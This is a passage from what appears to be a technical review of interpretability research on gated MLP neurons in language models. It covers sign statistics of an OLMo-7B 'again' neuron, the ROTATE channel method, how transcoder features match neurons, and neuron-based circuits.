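| strongest activation before "often" | −3.48 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| strongest activation before "meanwhile" and similar words | 5.12 | −5.12 | −5.12 |

The gate weight doesn't change, as the symmetry requires. The example before "often" is also the same passage, about a door. *GLUScope* mentions that it preprocesses the weights but leaves the details to another paper, so the flip is an inference, though there is little reason to doubt it. The rest of this discussion uses the signs in *GLUScope*, which make the gate–up cosine +0.7164.

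With these signs, both reading weights respond to the absence of "again", and the down weight promotes "again". The neuron thus appears to work against the current prediction by adding "again" when the stream points away from it, as one would expect of a depletion neuron. The weights alone don't show which contexts trigger it. Since the gate and up weights are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the gate and up values to usually have the same sign, which would make most activations positive.

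### What GLUScope recorded

GLUScope is a dataset of activation records for all of OLMo-7B's neurons and a website with pages for a few of them. For each neuron, Gerstner and Schütze counted how often each of the four sign combinations of gate and up values occurred in 20 million tokens from Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. For each combination, they recorded the average and most extreme gate value, SiLU of the gate value, up value and activation. Each text appears at most once in a list of top examples, so one repetitive document can't fill the list. The run took about five days on one GPU. Making a page for another neuron then takes less than a minute, because the model doesn't have to process all the text again.

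The records for the "again" neuron contradict the expectation:

| Gate value | Up value | Share of tokens | Most extreme activation | Effect on "again" | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | lowers its score | next word is "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | negative | 17.34% | 1.58 | raises its score | next word is "again", or could be |
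| positive | positive | part of the remaining 15% | 3.48 | raises its score | no clear pattern |
| negative | positive | part of the remaining 15% | not stated | lowers its score | no clear pattern |

### How often the signs should agree

For inputs without a preferred direction, the angle between the gate and up weights determines how often each combination should occur. Only the part of the input in the plane of the two weights matters, and this part is equally likely to point anywhere in the plane. The gate value is positive over one half of the circle and the up value over another half. If the angle between the weights is θ, the two halves overlap over an angle of π − θ. In terms of the cosine c, this gives

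$$P(g>0,\;u>0)=\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin c}{2\pi}.$$

The gate and up values are both negative as often as they are both positive, and each of the two mixed-sign combinations has a probability of θ/2π, where θ is the angle between the gate and up weights. If the weights are perpendicular, each of the four combinations has a probability of one quarter. For the "again" neuron, θ is 44.2 degrees, so each same-sign combination should account for 37.7% of tokens and each mixed one for 12.3%. The actual share of tokens with a positive gate value and a negative up value is more than five times the predicted 12.3%.

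A share of 67.7% requires inputs that are asymmetric around zero; a different spread alone can't explain it. If the inputs were symmetric, every input x would be as common as its opposite −x. When x has a positive gate value and a negative up value, −x has the reverse, so the two mixed combinations would be equally common and neither could exceed 50%.

The most likely cause is a nonzero average input. If the average input produces a positive gate value and a negative up value, most tokens will produce the same signs unless something in the context shifts them. This can happen even though the gate and up weights have a cosine of 0.72, because the average input only needs a large enough component along the gate weight minus the up weight. This explanation is an inference, since neither paper reports the neuron's average gate and up values.

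If the two values are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.72, their averages would have to be about 0.94 standard deviations for the gate value and −1.04 for the up value to reproduce both published shares. This match isn't independent support, since one can nearly always find two averages that fit two percentages. But the same model predicts that the gate value is negative and the up value positive on fewer than one token in a thousand. It also predicts that the gate rests open, whereas Tuomi found that typical gates rest shut.

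The GLUScope dataset is enough to test both predictions without running the model again. It contains the share of each of the four combinations, and the overall average of the gate or up value is the mean of the four combinations' averages, weighted by those shares.

A nonzero average would also explain why the sign with the stronger activations was predicted wrongly. The ratio (1 + c)/(1 − c) compares the best possible inputs for each sign, but a typical input to this neuron lies partway towards the negative mode. The preferred direction for this mode, the unit-length gate weight minus the unit-length up weight, has a cosine of only 0.18 with the down weight. The label "again" is therefore a poor description of the inputs that produce the neuron's strongest and most common activations, although it describes what the neuron suppresses in response to them.

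### Where the readable examples are

The examples that best match the neuron's name have a negative gate value and a negative up value. They often occur on words like "once", where "again" is a likely continuation. The up value is strongly negative because the stream already points towards "again". The gate value is only slightly negative, so the activation is small but positive, and the neuron enriches here by raising the score of "again" further, even though it is a depletion neuron.

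An activation of 1.58 requires an up value of about −5.7 even at SiLU's minimum, and about −47 at a gate value of −5. The behavior therefore depends on a narrow range of negative gate values, where a ReLU gate would output zero.

An ordinary list of top activations would omit these examples. It would show cases with no recognisable theme at one end and the "meanwhile" cases at the other, so a reader who saw only this list might conclude that the projection to "again" was misleading.

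Gerstner and Schütze offer tentative explanations for the other cases. Before words like "meanwhile", the neuron may lower the score of "again" because "again" is a similar adverb that doesn't fit. When both values are positive, superposition may have made the stream point away from "again" for unrelated reasons, and the neuron may correct for this. They didn't switch the neuron off to see how the predictions change. But the neuron is in the last layer, so no later layer can cancel its output, and the sign of its direct effect on "again" is more certain than it would be in an earlier layer.

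The neuron also fits the negative correlation between a neuron's up–down cosine and how often its gate is open: its cosine is −0.85, and its gate is open on 68 to 83% of tokens. This correlation affects how to read top examples, because neurons with strongly positive cosines tend to have mostly shut gates, so their strongest examples may represent a small fraction of the tokens they affect.

### When projection gives no usable name

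The six main case studies are from layers 28 to 31 of a 32-layer model. In most other neurons, the down weight may act mainly through later layers, in which case its projection describes an effect that hardly reaches the output. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) examined this in ungated models trained for the study, the largest with 405 million parameters. It compared each neuron's projection with the effect of removing the neuron. Few neurons noticeably changed the next-token scores, and most of those that did were in the last blocks. Most neurons acted by changing what later neurons read.

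Before projecting, they subtract the average of the output weight's coordinates and multiply the result by the learned scale of the final normalisation, since the stream passes through that normalisation before the unembedding. They also repeat the projection with the top one, four or eight directions of the unembedding removed, to see whether these dominate the list.

Oh and colleagues point out that if a gated neuron's gate is usually shut, the gate's average output is negative, so the neuron's typical response to its up weight has the opposite sign from what the weights suggest. The "again" neuron shows this reversal on some tokens.

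A readable list of words also doesn't guarantee that the neuron's behavior can be explained. Gerstner and Schütze looked at several dozen other neurons, many of them noticed because they activated strongly on a particular name. The gate weight of neuron 30.3143 projects to words for authorities, such as "officials" and "investigators", and its up weight, with the sign reversed, projects to words like "reportedly" and "allegedly". The neuron activates on "Philippines", and Gerstner and Schütze could not explain why.

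### Splitting a weight into several names

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) address neurons whose projections have no clear theme. Their method, ROTATE, searches near a weight vector for directions with much higher kurtosis. They call these directions vocabulary channels and treat each one as a separate concept in the weight.

Researchers had previously linked some neurons in Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B to single concepts. The median such neuron has a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. A weight with low kurtosis might therefore be a mixture of several directions with high kurtosis.

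To find a channel v, ROTATE reflects the weight vector w in a plane that it can adjust:

$$v=w-2\,\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h$$

The learned vector h sets the orientation of the plane. A reflection keeps the length of w and can turn it to any direction, so ROTATE is in effect searching over all directions. It starts from a random h, which in a space with thousands of dimensions leaves v very close to w. It then adjusts h by gradient descent to minimise

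$$\mathcal L=-\lambda\log\!\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(z)\big)+1-\cos(v,w),$$

where z now contains the token scores of v. The first term rewards high kurtosis and the second penalises moving away from w, with λ setting the balance. After finding a channel, ROTATE ignores the tokens that score furthest from the mean and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector. Ignoring them is essential. Without this step, 20 searches kept returning to nearly the same direction and explained 19% of the weight vector's length, compared with 78% when the tokens were masked.

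The channels of neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B show two roles that a single list of top tokens could hardly show together. One channel of its gate weight contains forms of "negative" and another contains "until". In the up weight, a channel for "negative" and "positive" gives positive up values on text about polarity, and a channel for "until" gives negative up values on text about delays. The neuron reaches an activation of 2.76 on code with comparisons and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence containing "wasn't until 1817". The channels of the down weight match both roles. Positive activations promote "negative", "positive", dashes and closing brackets, while negative ones promote "wasn't", "until" and "waiting".

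### How well the channels predict behavior

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. This is a harder test than the OLMo case studies because nobody chose the neurons for being readable. A language model wrote a description of each gate channel from its top 50 tokens and some text examples, so naming the channels requires text even though ROTATE doesn't.

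In the faithfulness test, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fit a description and 40 neutral ones. The description passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the fitting sentences. In the completeness test, a language model saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The comparison method used sparse autoencoder features that align with the same weight. For each test, the table shows the better result from two versions of this method.

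| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Autoencoder | Random | Completeness: ROTATE | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE scored higher everywhere, but more than half of its descriptions failed the faithfulness test in Gemma. The random baseline is also well above the 5% expected at a significance threshold of 0.05, so some descriptions probably pass for reasons unrelated to the concept they name.

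Two simpler methods did much worse in a small test on 20 Gemma neurons per method or layer. One repeatedly took the next 50 tokens from the ordinary projection and treated each batch as a channel. Its faithfulness was 0.10 and its completeness 4%. These scores average the first batch with many batches further down the list, so they don't show that ordinary projection is useless. They do suggest that reading further down the list isn't enough to recover a neuron's other concepts.

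The channels' tokens rank far from the top of the original list. In a sample of 20 gate weights, 97.1% of these tokens ranked outside the top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds concepts that ordinary projection misses. But random tokens would have a median rank of about 128,000, which raises a concern. A flexible search could find directions with high kurtosis near almost any vector, and their top tokens might come mostly from what the search added. The faithfulness scores are the best answer to this concern, since invented concepts shouldn't predict activations better than random ones. Different random starts also found similar channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs, but this shows only that the search is stable.

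The ablation results need similar caution. Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each text to the channel most aligned with its stream vector. Removing that channel from the weight brought the activation close to zero, while removing another channel barely changed it. Some of this difference follows from the assignment itself, because the assigned channel is by definition the one that overlaps most with that input. To test the down weight, they inserted it into the model as if it were a token and had the model generate text from it. Removing a channel cut the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87 to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14 to 24% on average, with wide variation between cases.

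ROTATE was most useful for describing activations below the strongest. Avrahamy and colleagues combined channels of the gate and up weights into two descriptions per neuron, one for each sign of the activation. For 150 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model judge compared these with descriptions from an elaborate pipeline based on top-activating examples. On texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, the judge preferred ROTATE's descriptions in 63 to 69% of comparisons. On the strongest activations, ROTATE nearly tied with a simpler baseline that combined top-activating examples with ordinary projection. In a sample of 50 comparisons, the judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

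On a high-end GPU, finding 50 channels for each weight vector in one layer takes about 3.8 hours for Gemma 2 2B and 6.7 hours for Llama 3.1 8B. The method also assumes that concepts correspond to small sets of tokens. It can't name neurons that track a token's position or adjust the model's overall confidence. It has to exclude "glitch tokens", which are rarely trained and have extreme vectors, because they would otherwise pull the search toward them.

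The faithfulness and completeness tests used only the gate weight, and the completeness test used only strongly activating texts, so they do not show whether ROTATE can explain cases like "once again", where the gate is slightly shut and the up weight supplies most of the signal. Avrahamy and colleagues also split the gate and up weights separately. They did not try applying ROTATE to the unit-length sum and difference of the two, which would directly give channels for each sign of the activation.

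## Comparing neurons with the features that transcoders learn

The up-plus-gate rule comes from the formula for a gated neuron. Transcoders, the subject of *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), provide an independent check because they don't assume the rule. Each transcoder feature has a single encoder vector and no gate, and training adjusts that vector to help reproduce the layer's output without using the layer's weights. If many encoder vectors still align with some neuron's up plus gate or up minus gate, the rule describes something about how the layer behaves on real text.

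It isn't obvious that they should. For example, a neuron might have perpendicular gate and up weights of length 1, with gate and up values g and u that are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best linear predictor of its activation then uses only the up weight's direction, because raising g increases the activation when u is positive and lowers it when u is negative, and these effects cancel on average.

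But a transcoder feature fires rarely, and this changes the answer. Let θ be the angle between the encoder and the up weight, measured towards the gate weight, and let s be the input's component along the encoder. If the feature fires only when s exceeds a threshold, the average of g·u on the tokens where it fires is

$$\tfrac12\sin(2\theta)\,\big(\mathbb E[s^2]-1\big),$$

where the expectation covers only those tokens. This is largest at θ = 45°, which is the direction of up plus gate. With a threshold of 3 and a GELU gate, the neuron's average activation on those tokens is about 4.8 if the encoder lies along the sum, 0.9 if it lies along the up weight and 0 if it lies along the gate weight. A feature that must account for much of a neuron's output while firing rarely should therefore lie along the sum.

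### How the matching works

Shabalin and Piotrowski compare each transcoder feature with every neuron in the layer. They take the cosine between the feature's encoder and each of the neuron's two effective encoders, w_u + w_g and w_u − w_g, and the cosine between the feature's decoder and the neuron's down weight, w_d. They call the feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.6 for the same neuron, though some of their analyses use 0.7. A feature that copies the neuron's negative mode should have an encoder along w_g − w_u, the direction that mode responds to, and a decoder along −w_d.

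Such matches can't be due to chance. In Gemma 3 4B, a layer has 20,480 effective encoders, and a typical transcoder for it has 262,144 features. If these were all random directions, the largest cosine among the more than five billion pairs would be about 0.13. In most of the transcoders, the matches also form a separate group with high cosines on both sides, although the cosine threshold that best separates this group from the rest varies from 0.6 to 0.9.

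They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, seven of which are in the table. The Gemma 3 transcoders come from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 collection. The first two columns of figures are for one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last two are averages over the first and second halves of the model, with a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Share of all features | Share of activations | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
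|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |

Neuron features are a minority in every transcoder, but they often account for most of the activations because they fire more than ten times as often as other features on average. The highest shares of activations, such as 82.8% for Gemma 3 27B, are for a single layer at the looser threshold. Across the second half of that model, the share is 55% at the stricter threshold.

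Early layers have fewer neuron features in most models. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of features that match a neuron starts near zero and rises through the middle layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy. Qwen 3 1.7B shows the opposite pattern, with neuron features accounting for 26% of activations in the first half of the layers and 14% in the second. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the Qwen transcoders as weak, so the difference may come from the transcoders rather than the model.

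They attribute the growing share of neuron features in larger Gemma models to the number of neurons, since the transcoders all have the same width. This can only be part of the reason, because from 1B to 27B the number of neurons per layer roughly triples, while the share of features that match a neuron rises sixfold. The 27B transcoder has about 2.3 neuron features for each neuron and sign, compared with 1.1 in the 1B transcoder, so it must also contain more near-duplicates.

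### Does the match single out the sum?

These thresholds do not distinguish a feature that matches the sum from one that matches only the up weight. If gate and up are perpendicular and equally long, their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so a feature exactly on the up weight would pass both thresholds. A transcoder that had learned only up weights could therefore appear to confirm the rule. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not compare the encoders with either weight alone.

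Higher cosines are more informative. A feature with a cosine of 0.9 with the sum must have a cosine of at least 0.33 with each of the two weights, so it can't be a copy of just one. If its cosine with the sum is above 0.92, it must be closer to the sum than to either weight.

Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled features from seven layers of Gemma 3 4B, choosing ones whose decoders had a cosine of at least 0.8 with some neuron's down weight. They sorted 198 of these features by how well their encoders matched, and in 119 the encoder's cosine with the effective encoder was at least 0.85. None of those 119 encoders can lie along the up weight alone if the gate and up weights are close to perpendicular and similar in length. This is good evidence that many encoders include both weights, but it doesn't show that the two contribute equally.

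For each feature in the same sample, Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the feature fires. They used the AUC, which is the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random token where the feature fires than on one where it doesn't. A value of 0.5 means no relationship.

| Encoder's cosine with the effective encoder | Features | Median AUC |
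|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 29 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 15 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 35 | 0.98 |
| 0.85 to 1 | 119 | 0.998 |

All of these features write in nearly the same direction as their neuron, but only those that also read along its effective encoder fire when it is active, so matching decoders alone would be misleading. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that as a transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B grows from 32,000 to 262,000 features, the share of neurons matched by at least one feature rises from 78% to 93%. This count compares only decoders, so it does not test the up-plus-gate rule.

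One could test this directly by scaling each neuron's gate and up weights to length 1, projecting the matched encoder onto the plane they span, and recording its angle. Features that follow the rule would cluster midway between the two weights, and features that copy the up weight would cluster on it. The test would need only two dot products per feature.

Even an accurate neuron feature doesn't fully reproduce its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron is among the layer's 32 most active neurons. The neuron's median rank is 12 on tokens where its feature is the most active one, but about 250 on tokens where the feature is only the 32nd most active.

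### Training choices and random seeds

The share of neuron features depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. To keep features sparse, a TopK transcoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, while a JumpReLU transcoder gives each feature its own learned threshold. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for 63.8% of activations in the Gemma Scope transcoder, which uses JumpReLU. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's own transcoders for the same layer, they account for about 47% with JumpReLU and 13 to 25%, depending on width, in the main TopK runs with 64 active features. The threshold for counting a feature as a neuron feature was 0.6 for Gemma Scope and 0.7 for the others, which explains some of the gap between them.

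Training twice from different random starting points can separate real structure from accidents of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this and called a feature shared if the other run contained a feature whose encoder and decoder cosine similarities with it were both above 0.7.

| Transcoder | Features | Shared between seeds | Neuron features | Both | Neuron features among shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
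| TopK | 32k | 9.8k | 8.1k | 7.6k | 78% |
| TopK | 262k | 20.4k | 14.2k | 12.6k | 62% |
| TopK | 1M | 22.0k | 11.5k | 10.5k | 48% |
| JumpReLU | 262k | 67k | 13k | at most 13k | at most 19% |

In the TopK transcoders, about 90% of neuron features reappear in the other run, compared with only about 3% of the remaining features at a width of 262,000. Neurons therefore predict very well which features TopK training will find again, which is hard to explain if the matches are accidental.

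Shabalin and Piotrowski go further and conclude that most of the features transcoders learn reliably are neuron features. Their JumpReLU run contradicts this as a general claim, because it has at least 54,000 shared features that don't match any neuron, about four times the number of neuron features. They acknowledge these features but don't explain them. Some might represent combinations of neurons, which a single-neuron analysis would miss.

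Initialisation has an even larger effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialised a transcoder's encoders along randomly chosen effective encoders, plus some noise, and its decoders at zero. After training, 92% of its encoders had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron's effective encoder, compared with 11% after an ordinary random start. They interpret this as structure that standard training fails to find.

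The encoder result is weak evidence for that, since the encoders may have stayed close to where they started. In ordinary TopK training, features that don't match a neuron keep a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting direction, so training often leaves encoders partly unchanged. The decoders are better evidence because they started at zero, with no initial direction, yet 93% of them ended up with a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron's down weight. But a cosine of 0.5 is a loose match. When Shabalin and Piotrowski required both cosines to exceed 0.6, 69% of the features in a transcoder with this initialisation did not meet the threshold.

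Changing the starting point had little effect on how well the transcoder worked. With 32 active features per token, the unexplained share of the output's variance rose from 0.195 to 0.209, while the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the transcoder in place fell from 1.29 to 1.16. Transcoders with very different encoders can therefore approximate the same layer about equally well, so one transcoder's encoders are not a unique description of what the layer reads.

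The neuron features from ordinary random initializations are the strongest evidence for the rule. Their encoders end up almost perpendicular to their starting directions, so training must have moved them to the effective encoders.

Some neurons would lack a match even if the rule were perfect. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a gated MLP to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B, using the same architecture and number of neurons. The trained MLP left only 2.3% of the output's variance unexplained but recovered just 72.6% of the original neurons at a threshold of 0.7. A neuron without a matching transcoder feature may therefore be just as real as one with a match.

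### Comparing derivatives

Another test asks whether the transcoder responds to small changes in its input the way the layer does. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. For an MLP layer it is a sum over neurons, and for a transcoder it is a sum over the features that are active on the token:

$$J_{\text{MLP}}=\sum_i w_{d,i}\,(\nabla a_i)^{\top},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\,e_f^{\top}$$

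Here d_f and e_f are the feature's decoder and encoder. When a neuron is strongly active, its gradient ∇a lies roughly along up plus gate or up minus gate, so a neuron feature contributes nearly the same matrix as its neuron, up to scale. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare the two Jacobians by flattening each matrix into a vector and taking the cosine between them.

For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine is about 0.3 with either all features of the Gemma Scope transcoder or only the neuron features. With only the other features, it is about 0.05. In five other Gemma Scope transcoders, neuron features also account for almost all of the agreement in late layers.

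Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the neuron features for their resemblance to the gate, up and down weights, and the layer's Jacobian consists of those same weights. The test is therefore not fully independent of the selection, and the neuron features were likely to match the Jacobian better than the rest. The more informative result is that the other features add almost nothing. A feature that merged a few related neurons should still overlap with their Jacobian terms, so either such features are rare or the overlap is small.

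The Jacobian also describes only very small changes. A feature could respond poorly to these and still correctly predict the effect of removing a whole concept from the input, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions here. An agreement of 0.3 is modest, and keeping an equal number of the most active neurons gives higher agreement, by 0.1 to 0.2 in late layers.

### Features that track position in a line

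Gurnee and colleagues found features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that fire at particular distances from the start of a line of text. Together, these features help the model predict where the line will break. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B by wrapping passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width, from 30 to 80 characters. For each feature and neuron, they plotted the average response against position in the line and kept the curves with a clear peak.

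Seven of the eight cleanest features in layer 20 have a curve that follows a single neuron's curve, and most of those seven also match that neuron's weights. Neuron 4858 has a matching feature for each sign of its activation, and the two features' curves correlate with the neuron's curves for those signs at 0.94 and 0.89. Counting this neuron as two features therefore describes it better than giving it one label.

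Across all layers, neuron features were less common, making up only 27 (19%) of the 142 features that passed the filter for a peaked curve. Shabalin and Piotrowski reasonably consider that filter too loose, but choosing the eight cleanest curves in one layer may also favour neuron features. A similar curve is also weak evidence of a match unless the weights are similar. One of the eight features had no matching neuron, yet 462 neurons had curves that correlated with its own at 0.7 or more.

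### Replacing the layer with its strongest neurons

If transcoder features are often copies of neurons, it might be enough to use the neurons themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruning test, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, compares neurons with transcoders on two measures. The reconstruction error is the share of variance in the layer's output that the substitute (the pruned neurons or the transcoder) does not explain. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a substitute that does no better than always outputting the average. The replacement error is the KL divergence between the original model's next-token predictions and those of the model with the substitute in place.

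Without further training, the neurons did badly on both measures. Their reconstruction error in Gemma 3 4B was above 1. An Anthropic team that built circuits from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, had also found that neurons did worse on both.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then added a linear correction to each layer. With y for the output of the pruned layer, the corrected output is

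$$\hat y = W y + b.$$

The matrix W starts as the identity, so at first it changes nothing. Training W and b for 10,000 steps to reduce both errors brought the replacement error below that of the transcoders, but the reconstruction error stayed higher. Also giving the correction the layer's input reduced the reconstruction error but not the replacement error. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behavior.

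The two errors can diverge, because a layer's output contains large components that later layers may ignore and small ones that matter. The comparison with transcoders is less convincing, because training optimised the correction directly for the model's predictions, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not report giving the transcoders the same correction. The same short training might have helped the transcoders too. A fair test would train W and b on the output of each substitute.

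Since the correction is linear, it can't add new nonlinear computation, which supports the claim that the strongest neurons contain most of the information the model needs. But it changes what each neuron writes from w_d to Ww_d. If W rotates these vectors far from the original down weights, the angles and token lists computed from w_d no longer describe the corrected version, which is the one that performs well. The cosine between w_d and Ww_d would show how far W rotates each vector.

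Other comparisons favour transcoders. In circuit graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders left less of the computation unexplained than neurons did, although the TopK transcoders did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski also cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and three colleagues in which learned features scored as more interpretable than neurons. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, a separate paper by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), compared two kinds of learned features and found that transcoders did better than sparse autoencoders. One explanation that fits all these results is that neurons are about as readable as features at their strongest activations but less readable across their full range.

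### Circuits built from neurons

A circuit is a small set of a model's units that accounts for one of its behaviors. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how many neurons a circuit needs with how many sparse autoencoder features it needs. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones and set all others to their average activations.

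About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly, which made the neuron circuits as small as those built from autoencoder features. One of the two choices that made this possible was to treat the activations a as the neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the layer's output, and switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This is expected, because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately but not on the coordinates of the output.

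The other choice was RelP, a method for estimating each unit's effect. It closely parallels the up-plus-gate rule. For SiLU, RelP writes the activation as f·g·u, where f is the sigmoid of the gate value, and treats f as a constant. It also halves the gradient that passes back through a product. The neuron then passes credit back to its input along

$$\tfrac{f}{2}\,(u\,w_g+g\,w_u).$$

This vector lies along up plus gate when the gate and up values are equal, and along up minus gate when they are opposite. Its dot product with the input x is the activation, f·g·u, so the gate and up weights each receive half of the credit. RelP therefore uses the same pair of directions as the effective encoders, but weights them correctly for each token instead of treating the two values as similar in size.

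Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the model. For the Dallas question, their method selected 257 neurons, and they sorted 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. They labeled each neuron with the sign of its activation, which is necessary for gated neurons.

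These are good results for neurons, but both tasks are simple, and people chose the 23 neurons by hand from a much longer list. The comparison also used sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders. Subject-verb agreement may happen to suit individual neurons. Arora and colleagues note that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Tigges and colleagues provide some evidence from a newer architecture in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), where they found sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

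### Neurons on a benchmark for learned features

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, evaluated neurons with SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders. Neurons and learned features scored in similar ranges on all eight measures. The autoencoders did slightly better on some, while neurons were less likely to split a simple concept, such as words starting with "S", across several units.

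Similar scores can also mean that a test is insensitive. One of the measures checks whether a few units are enough to detect a property such as sentiment. In Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder features reached an accuracy of 0.846 and neurons 0.827, but neurons in a model with random weights reached 0.798. Most of the score therefore does not depend on what the model learned. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten largest activations per token, accuracy fell to 0.768, below that of the random model.

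Their method may also underrate gated neurons, because it keeps the largest activations and counts a unit as active only when its value is positive. This suits ReLU neurons and autoencoder features but ignores a gated neuron's negative mode. Splitting each neuron by sign first, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do, would make it possible to test both modes against each concept.

Ye and colleagues also compared transcoder features with neurons and found that most features have no similar counterpart in the MLP. They suggest that transcoders may invent features instead of translating what the layer does. Their finding is compatible with the claim that many transcoder features are neurons, because the two results measure different things. In the Gemma Scope transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, only 9% of the features match a neuron, but they produce nearly two thirds of the activations. A feature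 that is active on a given token therefore probably matches a neuron.

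## Where reading one neuron at a time fails

Transcoders often copy single neurons, but a neuron's label can still be wrong or incomplete. A label that fits the strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones. Some concepts have no neuron of their own, and some computations need dozens of neurons. The weights can also show connections that rarely affect the output.

### Weaker activations

A neuron's top examples often share a theme that disappears further down the list. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with a sort test, which compares two units, each either one sign of a neuron or a transcoder feature. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is given ten excerpts on which unit A activates and ten on which unit B activates, then classifies a further excerpt as belonging to A or B. Chance accuracy is 50%, and each comparison had 500 trials.

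When the judge saw each unit's ten strongest excerpts, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. The researchers also divided each unit's recorded activations into ten equal groups by strength and showed the judge one excerpt from each group. On these excerpts, neurons scored clearly lower than transcoder features.

This comparison is slightly uneven. Neuron features fire less often than their neurons, so sampling the whole range probably reaches weaker activations for neurons. A higher cut-off for neurons might close part of the gap. But the test is also lenient towards polysemantic neurons. If a neuron responds to both rivers and programming keywords, the judge can still tell its excerpts from those of a comma neuron. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a neuron has a single meaning.

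Weak activations can be expected to be less informative, and one reason is that they often arise by chance. Suppose that on text unrelated to a neuron's concept, its gate and up values are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Using the approximation a ≈ g·u when the gate is open, the activation exceeds 1 in magnitude on about one token in ten, but exceeds 9 on only about one in 65,000. A concept that appears once in a few thousand tokens could then account for most of the strongest activations, while chance would account for most of the weak ones. Neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B is an exception, because it is easiest to interpret where its activation is small.

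Even strong activations can have several themes. Neuron 5039 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B activates positively on "red", but also on "transparent", "display", "visibility" and "redirect". Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that such activations form clusters, and that the other neurons active at the same time show which cluster a token belongs to.

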